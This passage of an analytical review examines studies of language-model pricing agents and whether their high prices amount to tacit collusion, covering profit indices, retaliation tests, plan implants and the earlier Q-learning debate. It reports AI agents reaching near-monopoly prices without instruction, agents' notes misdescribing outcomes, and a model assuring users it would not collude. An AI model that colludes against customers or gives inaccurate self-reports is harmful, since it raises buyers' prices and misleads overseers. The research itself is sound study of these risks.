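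Gemini held its price up and still earned much more than the competitive profit of $8.15, but DeepSeek benefited more from the pairing. DeepSeek's sellers had a profit index of 0.87 alongside Gemini, compared with 0.24 in markets with only DeepSeek sellers. The price gap persisted because Gemini seldom responded to being undercut once the market had settled.

Economists call this pattern price leadership. The leader keeps its price high and loses sales to firms that price slightly below it. Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they call anchor-and-harvest, between copies of one model with different interfaces, so a seller's role doesn't depend on its model alone.

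Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The gap between Claude and Gemini is small and comes from only six runs, because the other 14 were ties. The paper reports the same order in the all-model market, but its figures put Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek there. GPT earned the least in that market despite having the lowest average price, 1.36. The paper attributes this to bad timing, because GPT priced too high just after a rival cut its price and too low just after a rival raised it.

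A firm choosing a model would want to know what it could gain by being the only one to switch. The study doesn't show this because it included no markets in which three sellers used one model and the fourth used another.

### Mixing goals, algorithms and model sizes

Keppo and colleagues tested other kinds of mixture in the standard duopoly by matching a patient DeepSeek-R1 agent with 32 billion parameters (32B) against different opponents, with ten runs each.

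| Opponent | Price | Price elevation | Average periods until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient 32B agent | 1.801 | 22% | 195 |
| Patient agent with 14 billion parameters (14B) | 1.775 | 21% | 458 |
| Short-sighted 32B agent | 1.619 | 10% | 141 |
| Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.583 | 8% | 1,000 |
| Q-learning program with a fixed strategy | 1.506 | 2% | 1,000 |

**Patience.** In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one $1.60. At those prices, the short-sighted firm earns $29.8 and the patient firm $26.4, so the cheaper seller again earns more. The short-sighted agent followed its instructions almost perfectly, since the most profitable reply to $1.65 is $1.55, which would have earned it only about 30 cents more. One seller that keeps its price high can therefore raise both prices, even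 if the other ignores future profits.

The result for the same mixture of one patient and one short-sighted agent is harder to explain with GPT-5-mini. The average price was $1.999, although two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents had charged barely more than cost. If both firms charged $2, the short-sighted one could have raised its profit from $33 to $44 by cutting its price to about $1.69, so it was not maximizing immediate profit. The mixed pairs charged less than pairs of patient agents but came much closer to full monopoly profit, with an implied profit index of 0.96, compared with 0.14 for the patient pairs.

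**Algorithms.** Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning programs against each other until their strategies stopped changing, then had one compete against a language model for 1,000 periods. No run converged, so the table shows the lower of the two final prices. The average elevation must therefore have been at least 2 and 8 percent. Keppo and colleagues' collusion ratings reflect convergence more than price. They rate collusion as "low" with the learning program but "medium" in the experiment where only one agent saw its rival's prices, which had an elevation of 7 percent.

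Their explanation for the drop is that a Q-learning program can't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. Another possible explanation is that the program's strategy worked only with the partner it trained with. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they gave trained Q-learning programs new Q-learning opponents. Also, 1,000 periods may be too few for such a program to adapt. Pairing Q-learning programs that trained with different partners would show whether an unfamiliar opponent is enough to cause the drop.

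**Model size.** A 32B agent paired with a 14B agent reached nearly the same price as two 32B agents but took more than twice as long. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as the leader because it changed its price less often and wrote frequently about avoiding price wars. By the end of their example run, however, it charged about $1.75 and the smaller model about $1.80. At those prices, the larger model earns $34.3 and the smaller $30.0, so the larger model was in the follower's position, which is the more profitable one. Both models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so they probably differ less than models from separate companies.

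### How both studies can be right about mixing

Keppo and colleagues conclude that most kinds of mixture weaken collusion, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* finds no overall effect on the profit index. Much of the disagreement comes from their different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare each mixed pair with a pair of patient agents, which is the more collusive of their two single-type pairs, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* compares each mixed market with the average of its models.

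By the second method, mixing patient and short-sighted DeepSeek agents had almost no effect on the price. Pairs of patient agents charged 1.801 and pairs of short-sighted agents charged 1.472, an average of 1.637, while mixed pairs charged 1.619. The price was lower than the patient pairs' price because one agent was short-sighted, and the difference between the agents added very little. For GPT-5-mini, the average was 1.679 and mixed pairs charged 1.999, so mixing raised the price.

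A regulator needs the first comparison to learn whether a short-sighted entrant would lower prices more than a patient one, and the second to learn whether variety is valuable in itself.

The Q-learning result is more likely to be a real effect of mismatch, because pairs of Q-learning programs and pairs of patient language models both usually keep prices high on their own. Keppo and colleagues don't report a price for two Q-learning programs or for two 14B agents, so the second method can't be applied exactly to either mixture.

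### Newer models

In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues compared models from three companies in the standard duopoly. The scores are price indices, cut off at 0 and 1, and come from 12 runs for GPT-4.1 and 21 for each of the other models.

| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.71 | GPT-4.1: 0.32, then GPT-5: 0.04 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.42 | Claude 4 Sonnet: 0.14 |
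| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.46 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.29 |

In each family, the newer model priced closer to the competitive level. The drops for OpenAI and Anthropic are too large to be chance, but Google's could be chance because Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores varied widely between runs.

The decline did not continue with GPT-5.2, which had a price index of 0.70 in the runs described earlier. Fish and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2 ran at high reasoning effort and with a different agent design, whereas GPT-5 used its default effort. The increase could therefore come from the model, the extra reasoning or the agent design.

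*Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a blog post from the consultancy Keystone by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues, reports no sustained collusion with GPT-4o or o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used the P1 wording and ran each duopoly eight times, with each run lasting 3,000 periods, ten times the usual length. Prices drifted down towards the Bertrand–Nash level, and o3-mini got there faster. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that smarter models compete sooner.

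Experiment length may explain why this result seems to contradict GPT-4o's score of 0.71 in *EconEvals* and the 0.81 that Lu and colleagues found with P1. o3-mini needed 500 to 700 periods to reach the competitive price. GPT-4o took longer, and in some runs had not reached it after 3,000. A study that stopped at period 300 could have found high prices with both models. It is unclear whether high prices in other short experiments would also have fallen over more periods.

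The sample is also small. If a model colluded in 30 percent of runs, a set of eight would contain no collusion about 6 percent of the time. There are doubts about competence as well, since GPT-4o found the best price in only 33 percent of Bagaria and colleagues' monopoly runs, although it passed all three in *EconEvals*. (The 33 percent is itself puzzling, because no whole number of successes out of eight gives that figure.)

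None of these studies tests the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The 2026 experiments used GPT-5.2, slightly older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, or small and inexpensive ones. Scores fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and then rose with GPT-5.2, so they give little basis for predicting how current models would price.

### The same model in different studies

Comparisons between studies suggest that a model's tendency to collude is not fixed, although *Who Leads and Who Collects* calls it a fixed characteristic of the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a profit index of 0.79 with four sellers in that paper, but only 0.19 with three sellers in Lee and Park's experiment, even though an extra seller should make collusion harder. GPT-5 scored 0.04 in *EconEvals* and 0.56 in Lee and Park's duopoly. The first figure is a price index, but converting it to a profit index would raise it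 only to about 0.07.

Lee and Park's agents had a much shorter memory than those in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, and Lee and Park scored whole runs instead of the last 50 periods. Either difference could affect the scores. Each score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, and the ranking of models may change with the set-up.

### What to record about the model

A study should report the following for every seller, since mixed markets can combine different settings:

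- **Exact version.** "GPT-5" is not enough, because GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano have behaved very differently. The provider's full identifier is better, although one like "deepseek-flash" has no version number and could later refer to a different model. For open models, the record should include any compression of the weights.
- **Reasoning setting.** Providers offer different controls. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Claude and DeepSeek had reasoning switched off, while the lowest setting for Gemini and GPT was "minimal". The paper also gives the average output per call, 73 to 112 tokens (word fragments), which helps show that the settings were comparable.
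- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random the output is. *Who Leads and Who Collects* left it at each provider's default, 1.0, and notes that GPT-5 models reject any other value. Lee and Park list 0.7 for all their models, including GPT-5, so the value they report may not be the one that GPT-5 used.
- **Dates of the runs.** Providers can change or withdraw a model without notice. Google had retired Gemini 1.5 Pro before Fish and colleagues could include it in one of their later tests. *Who Leads and Who Collects* gives the hours of its two sessions, on 16 and 17 September 2026, and compares their results. Only one of the eleven markets differed significantly between sessions, which could easily happen by chance.

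## Deciding whether high prices are collusion

If two sellers finish a run charging $1.80 each, their price index is 0.72, regardless of how they reached that price. Researchers calculate the index's competitive and monopoly benchmarks from demand and costs alone, so they need other evidence to learn why the price is high.

One possible cause of high prices is that each seller avoids undercutting the other because it expects retaliation. At $1.80, even brief retaliation would deter a cut. A seller that cut to $1.61 would gain about $3.70 in that period, then lose about $5.10 if its rival matched the cut for one period.

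The sellers may instead have stopped trying new prices too soon. If neither has tried a price below $1.75, neither has data showing that a lower price would be more profitable. Or they may have anchored on a high, round opening price, as the Gemini sellers did when they opened at 3.00 and stayed there.

Imitation can also raise prices. In one run with identical goods, Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after selling nothing. From period 3, the language model matched the rule's price exactly. Because tied sellers split the customers, the rule always made a sale and kept raising its price. By period 21, both were charging the ceiling, which is the monopoly price in that market, and neither had cut its price, so there were no cuts to punish.

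High prices are likely to last longer when retaliation sustains them than when agents have simply missed a profitable price cut. One firm can end high prices of the second kind by buying a better agent, which will find the missed cut, but if rivals retaliate, the better agent will find that cutting prices is unprofitable.

### Definitions that disagree

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) uses the term "algorithmic collusion" for any case in which learning algorithms push prices above the one-period Nash equilibrium. Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn (2024) add the condition that no human designed the algorithms to produce that outcome. They chose a broad definition because they thought it too early for a precise one. Fish and colleagues use the term in this sense.

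Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments gives firms a reason to keep prices above the competitive level. Under this definition, researchers have to know how the agents would respond to a price cut, even if no cut ever happens.

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law. They describe "price regimes" instead, such as a lasting high price or repeated cycles.

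The same results can meet one definition and fail the other:

| Case | Supracompetitive outcome that no human designed | Rewards and punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Patient Q-learning programs that punish price cuts | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning programs without memory that settle well above cost | Yes | No, because they can't react to past prices |
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers with a profit index of 0.79 | Yes | Unproven |
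| Four Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 | Yes by price, no by profit | No sign of any |
| Agents that a firm instructs to punish price cuts | No | Yes |

The broad definition doesn't specify whether the "outcome" is price or profit. This matters in the Gemini case, where the sellers charged more than a cartel would but earned less than half their competitive profit.

A study can avoid much of the confusion by stating its definition of collusion next to its index. The broad definition is enough for measuring harm to customers, who pay the same whatever causes the high prices, but a study needs the strict definition to claim that its agents have learned to sustain high prices against a rival that tries to undercut them.

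### What each cause predicts

Interventions can separate causes that produce identical price histories. These are the typical predictions, though a real agent may combine several causes:

| Cause | Rival makes a one-period cut | Rival makes a one-period increase | Rival never changes its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Cuts in response, then returns to the high price | Little reaction needed | Learns to undercut |
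| Failure to explore | Little reaction, so the cut pays | Little reaction | Stays too high |
| Anchoring | Stays near its opening price | Stays near its opening price | Stays near its opening price |
| Imitation | Follows the price down | Follows the price up | Copies the rival |

The last column is the fixed-price test from earlier sections. Bichler and colleagues' Gemini 3 Flash agent undercut a fixed-price rival by about the right amount but held back from undercutting a copy of itself. That result makes imitation and poor exploration unlikely explanations for this agent's high prices.

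Changing the starting prices tests whether agents anchor on them. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) started pairs of GPT-5-mini agents from different prices. Without any history or strategic advice, the agents charged the competitive price unless the starting prices were already collusive. A high final price may therefore show only that these agents keep a high starting price, not that they can raise a low one.

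### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained Q-learning programs to cut its price for one period. The rival also cut its price, both prices then recovered, and the program that was forced to cut lost money overall.

The recovery and the loss are better evidence of collusion than the rival's price cut. If a firm at 1.78 cuts to its most profitable price, about 1.61, and its rival expects that price to last, the rival's most profitable response is about 1.53. The Q-learning rival dropped to roughly 1.54, which is close to what a firm merely adjusting to a cheaper competitor would have charged. But such a firm would have had no reason to return to 1.78 afterwards.

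The test suits language models because an experimenter can save a run and restart it from any period. For example, the experimenter could save a run at period 250, replace one agent's price with the most profitable cut, and let both agents continue for 20 periods. Since the models' outputs are partly random, the experimenter should repeat this many times and compare the results with an equal number of continuations without the cut to measure its effect. If the agent whose price was cut earns more total profit with the cut than without it, the rival's reaction was too weak to deter the cut.

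The agent forced to cut its price will see a price in its history that it never chose, and may write notes to explain it. The rival can't see those notes, so its response is the cleaner measure. Testing cuts of different sizes also helps, because an agent may ignore a two-cent cut but respond to a twenty-cent one.

Forcing a price *increase* is a useful extra check, because an imitator will follow it. However, Epivent and Lambin (2022) found that Calvano and colleagues' programs punish increases as well as cuts. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, agree that this is puzzling but still count the behavior as collusion, since the grim trigger strategy also punishes a rival that raises its price.

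### How often settled sellers retaliate

*Who Leads and Who Collects* measures how sellers respond to price cuts that occur naturally in ordinary runs. It counts a "fresh undercut" when a rival first moves its price at least a cent below a seller's, then checks whether the seller cuts its own price in the next period. Each model's figures combine all the markets it took part in.

| Model | Cuts after a fresh undercut, periods 2–30 | Cuts after a fresh undercut, later periods | Any price change, later periods |
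|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51% | 22% | 8% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% | 27% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% | 23% |

Once their markets had settled, the two most collusive models did not respond to about four in five undercuts, which the paper describes as a refusal to retaliate. This fits poorly with the idea that a reliable threat of punishment kept their prices high.

That description is a little too strong, because both models did react to undercuts, though not often. Claude changed its price in 3 percent of later periods, so an 18 percent chance of a cut after an undercut is at least six times its usual rate. Gemini responded at nearly three times its usual rate.

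Many of the undercuts were also tiny. The paper reports that one period after an undercut, the seller was within two cents of the undercutting rival 48 percent of the time for Gemini and 59 percent for Claude. Sellers cut their own prices much less often than that, so in at least 26 percent of Gemini's cases and 41 percent of Claude's, the seller was that close without having lowered its price. Either the undercut was no more than two cents or the rival had already raised its price again. In a four-seller market at the monopoly price, a two-cent undercut costs each of the other sellers about 1.6 percent of its profit. Ignoring such a small undercut is weak evidence of how a seller would respond to a cut of 40 cents.

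However, larger undercuts sometimes went unpunished. DeepSeek sellers stayed about six cents below Gemini sellers on average and earned more. Retaliation strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable would have closed that gap.

The sellers may have become cautious because of the frequent price cuts in the first 30 periods. But each agent was given only the latest 20 periods and two short notes. By period 60 the early cuts were no longer in its price table, so it could draw on them only through the notes.

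### Regressing price on the rival's last price

A regression estimates the average response to a rival across many periods. Fish and colleagues used

p_i(t) = constant + γ p_i(t − 1) + δ p_j(t − 1) + error,

where p_i is an agent's price, p_j is its competitor's, and the constant differs for each firm in each run. Here δ measures the response to the competitor and is not a discount factor, while γ measures how much the agent's own price persists. They used periods 101 to 300 of the GPT-4 duopolies and estimated the equation separately for prompts P1 and P2, of which P1 led to higher prices.

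| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor's last price, δ | 0.103 (standard error 0.046) | 0.022 (0.013) |
| Own last price, γ | 0.484 (0.102) | 0.280 (0.083) |

If its competitor cut its price by ten cents, a P1 agent would charge about one cent less in the next period, and a P2 agent about a fifth of a cent less. Because prices persist from one period to the next, a permanent ten-cent cut would eventually lower the P1 agent's price by about two cents (10 × 0.103/(1 − 0.484)). Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over several periods.

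A positive δ doesn't demonstrate punishment, because in the standard duopoly a firm that simply maximizes its current profit also lowers its price when its rival does. The slope of its best reply is s_i s_j/(1 − s_i), where s_i and s_j are the two firms' shares, and it is about 0.42 at the competitive price. Such a firm would respond to a permanent ten-cent cut with a cut of about four cents, twice the P1 agent's response.

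If both agents' prices drift down during a run, δ could also be positive even if neither agent responded to the other. The constant for each firm and run removes differences in price level but not this drift.

Fish and colleagues also conclude that P1 agents reward and punish more steeply than P2 agents. The estimates of δ for the two differ by about 1.7 standard errors, so the evidence for a difference is suggestive at best.

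A linear regression may also miss the punishment that theory describes. Under grim trigger, for instance, an agent does not respond to small random price movements but reacts sharply to a real cut. Estimating separate coefficients for price cuts and increases, and for large and small changes, would be more informative.

### Implanting a plan

The regression doesn't show what the agents were trying to do, so Fish and colleagues looked for evidence in the agents' written plans. Of the 88,419 sentences in those plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. P1 agents wrote about 60 percent of the 221.

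To test whether such sentences affect prices, they reset each of the 42 runs to each period from 2 through 13. They replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights file, and compared its next price with the one it had originally set. Repeating this for both agents with three different sentences gave 3,024 comparisons. They then did the same with four sentences about undercutting, which gave another 4,032.

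| Implanted plan | All runs | P1 runs | P2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

With the unit cost scaled to $1, the average changes are just under four cents in each direction. Fish and colleagues put each at about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, but that markup is 92.5 cents, so each is slightly above 4 percent.

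They acknowledge that the effect combines several changes, since the agent lost its old plan and insights and also gained a new sentence. Comparing the two implants largely solves this problem because both involved the same erasure. The gap between them is 7.0 cents for P1 and 8.3 cents for P2, so the plan's content mattered about equally with both prompts.

This comparison also helps explain why the price-war sentence raised prices more with P2. Averaged over both kinds of implant, prices fell by about 1.5 cents with P1 and rose by about 1.7 cents with P2. Removing the original notes seems to have brought the two groups closer together, which supports Fish and colleagues' view that P1 agents' notes already leaned towards avoiding price wars, even without using the phrase.

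Another limit they acknowledge is that the agents rarely mentioned price wars. The experiment shows that a plan that mentions price wars raises prices, but not how much of the total price increase comes from such plans. It also measures only the next price in an early period, well before the outcome window.

Another problem is that the implanted sentences contain instructions. An agent could follow the instruction to avoid "drastic drops in our price" without expecting any retaliation. A better test would implant only beliefs, comparing the prices an agent sets after "the competitor has matched every price cut we made" with those it sets after "the competitor has never reacted to our price cuts". If the first sentence led to higher prices, the expectation of retaliation would be the likely reason.

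### Looking for a strategy that beats the agent

If retaliation protects a high price, a rival shouldn't be able to profit by exploiting the agent. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can cooperate but each does better in any single round by defecting. A player using "always cooperate" never defects, one using "tit for tat" copies the other player's last move, and one using "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

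All three earn about 58 to 60 points with the cooperative partners they trained with. Luo and colleagues then calculate the strategy that earns the most against each of them, called the best response.

| Strategy | Its score against its best response | The best response's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 11.8 | 59.2 |
| Always cooperate | 11.6 | 59.7 |

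Records of these strategies cooperating would look the same, but only tit for tat makes cooperation the opponent's best choice.

Luo and colleagues apply the same test to pricing agents. They limit GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano to four prices, which makes 16 possible pairs of last-period prices. For each pair, they query the model 16 times and record how often it chooses each price. They then compute the most profitable strategy against those choices. The method assumes the agent reacts only to the last pair of prices, although its prompt contains a longer history. An agent that reacts to a rival's price cut from ten periods ago could therefore be harder to exploit than the calculation suggests.

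The researchers also let firms choose between agents with different instructions and histories. Two versions of GPT-5-mini formed equilibria in which neither firm could gain by switching to any of the other five versions tested, and their profits were close to those of full collusion. One was given a history of play against a robustly collusive Q-learning program. The other was given a history of play against tit for tat, along with advice to predict and respond to the other seller's strategy. Both agents had therefore been supplied with examples of cooperation and didn't discover it on their own.

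Most of the language models' strategies resembled grim trigger. The version trained on tit for tat was more forgiving, and with some partners it restored high prices after a long period of competition.

Luo and colleagues found no credible threats between their pretrained agents. A threat is credible if carrying it out is in the punisher's interest when the time comes. Human managers might not carry out a punishment that hurts their own firm, but software may carry it out automatically. An agent can therefore deter price cuts even though its strategy fails the usual test for an equilibrium.

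In Luo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini agents without a supplied history mostly competed, unlike Fish and colleagues' agents. Luo and colleagues couldn't repeat the original experiment because the older models were no longer available. They also used a different design, with only four prices and 50 periods. The highest available price was the monopoly price, so agents couldn't choose the very high prices that GPT-5-mini agents chose in Keppo and colleagues' experiment when told to value future profit.

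Bichler and colleagues state a more general version of the test. It requires that, from any situation that recurs in a run, no agent can raise its discounted profit by more than a small amount by switching strategies while its rival keeps responding as before. They didn't run this test and don't claim that their high-price markets are equilibria.

One of their matchups comes close to a practical version. A learning program called coin betting, which uses the rival's prices to calculate what each of its own prices would have earned, priced one or two steps below their language-model agent and earned 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. The agent kept its price high for about 200 periods before lowering it, and both prices then fell to about 0.19. If this was retaliation, it came far too late to deter the undercutting.

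### The dispute over Q-learning

Researchers had the same argument about Q-learning before language models set prices. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learning firms produced less than the Nash quantity, which raised prices, and called the result collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that output fell further when the firms were short-sighted and had no memory. Collusion can't be an equilibrium under those conditions, so the firms had probably failed to learn their best strategy.

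According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) and Abada and Lambin (2023) raise the same objection, that insufficient exploration can produce outcomes that only seem collusive.

Calvano and colleagues (2023) call collusion genuine if the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, and spurious if prices are high only because the programs miss chances to earn more. They compared two ways of exploring in a market with identical goods, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, and ran 1,000 simulations for each setting.

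With "optimistic" starting values, a program begins with profit estimates that are too high for every price. Each price it tries earns less than estimated, so it moves on to another until the estimates match real profits. With random exploration, it picks prices at random, very often at first and less often later.

| Program | Optimistic starting values | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Well above cost | About 1.07, the lowest available price above cost |
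| Remembers one period, ignores future profit | High | Competitive |
| Remembers one period, very patient | High | High, with over 80% of monopoly profit |

With random exploration, prices rose only when collusion was possible, and the programs punished forced price cuts. When the programs began with optimistic starting values instead, prices were high even when collusion was impossible, and in those cases the programs did not punish forced cuts.

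Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) propose that programs get stuck because they update one estimate at a time. Such a program revises its estimate for defecting faster than its estimate for cooperating, and it can end up alternating between the two. More random exploration prevents this.

The exchange supports both sides in part. Q-learning programs can learn real punishment strategies, but a high price alone doesn't show that they have.

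*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) complicates this two-way division by showing that prices can exceed the competitive level even when neither seller threatens the other. In its model, one seller commits to a learning algorithm and the other chooses its prices in response.

The standard duopoly offers a simpler example of how commitment can raise prices. Suppose one firm fixes its price at $1.64 and the other always charges its most profitable price for the current period, about $1.55. The first earns $23.7 and the second $29.5, compared with $22.3 each under competition. The second firm isn't punishing anyone or giving up current profit. The first could earn $25.4 for one period by cutting its price to about $1.50, but it does better by staying at $1.64 because its rival would respond to the cut by lowering its own price.

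Hartline, Wang and Zhang propose a different kind of test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), based on a seller's regret, which is the profit it could have added by pricing differently against the prices its rivals actually charged. The test uses *calibrated* regret, which is checked separately for each price the seller charged. For example, would the seller have earned more by charging something else every time it charged $1.80? Two sellers can't keep prices supracompetitive if neither has calibrated regret. They can if the test only compares each seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned.

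In the example above, the firm at $1.64 would fail this test and its rival would pass. Two firms that collude through retaliation would also fail, and so would two firms that never explored. The test can therefore rule out competitive pricing, but it doesn't identify what the firms are doing instead. Researchers can calculate regret in a simulated market without new runs because they know the demand formula.

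### What carries over to language models

Language models have no table of estimated values, so they can't get stuck in the way that Banchio and Mantegazza describe, but they can still stop exploring. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, 33 percent of Gemini sellers and 41 percent of Claude sellers never changed their price after period 30.

The most useful lesson from the Q-learning dispute is to test agents where collusion is impossible, as Keppo and colleagues did in their control with short-sighted agents. The short-sighted DeepSeek agents charged the competitive price, which counts against the explanation that high prices are spurious. The short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged barely more than cost, far below the competitive price, so the control is of little help for that model.

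The other version of the test removes the agents' memory. Period 1 of every run already meets this condition, since agents have no history and so nothing to punish. Claude and Gemini still opened well above the monopoly price, at 2.50 and 3.00. If they received no history in later periods either, they would presumably keep charging about the same. The four-seller market would then have a price index of 1.6 or more, even though collusion would be impossible.

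Language models also differ from Q-learning programs in the information they start with. A Q-learning program learns to avoid price cuts only if it experiences the consequences. A language model has been trained on text about price wars, and Fish and colleagues think its training text may even include academic papers and court cases on antitrust. It may avoid price cuts because it predicts retaliation that its actual rival would never carry out.

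An agent that keeps its price high because it wrongly expects its rival to retaliate against a cut does not fit well into either genuine or spurious collusion. It has a strategic reason for the high price, but a bolder rival could exploit its mistake. Researchers can force price cuts to test whether the rival retaliates, and implant beliefs about retaliation to test whether the agent acts on them. A study needs both tests to tell justified caution from unjustified caution.

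### What the agents' written reasons can show

The implant experiments show that an agent's notes can change its next price, but they don't establish that the notes accurately describe how the model chose an earlier price. Bichler and colleagues treat the notes as another kind of behavior to check against prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* likewise uses them as description, not as evidence of a mechanism.

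Counting words can point in the wrong direction. Among GPT-4 agents, those with the higher-priced prompt wrote more about avoiding price wars. Across models, there is no such pattern:

| Model | Notes that mention a price war | Notes that mention collusion | Profit index in its own market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4% | 21% | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 26% | 23% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 53% | 34% | 0.24 |
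| GPT | 4% | 0.1% | −0.15 |

DeepSeek agents wrote the most about both price wars and collusion but had a much lower profit index than Claude or Gemini agents. Half of the markets with only DeepSeek agents ended close to the competitive price and half well above it, but the agents described both outcomes as tacit collusion. An investigator relying on their notes would have wrongly concluded that sellers were colluding in the markets that ended near the competitive price.

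A model's assurance that it won't collude is no more reliable. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers if it helped set their prices. It replied that it would not, and that colluding is illegal in many places. In their experiment, an earlier version of GPT-4 had reached near-monopoly profits without being told to collude.
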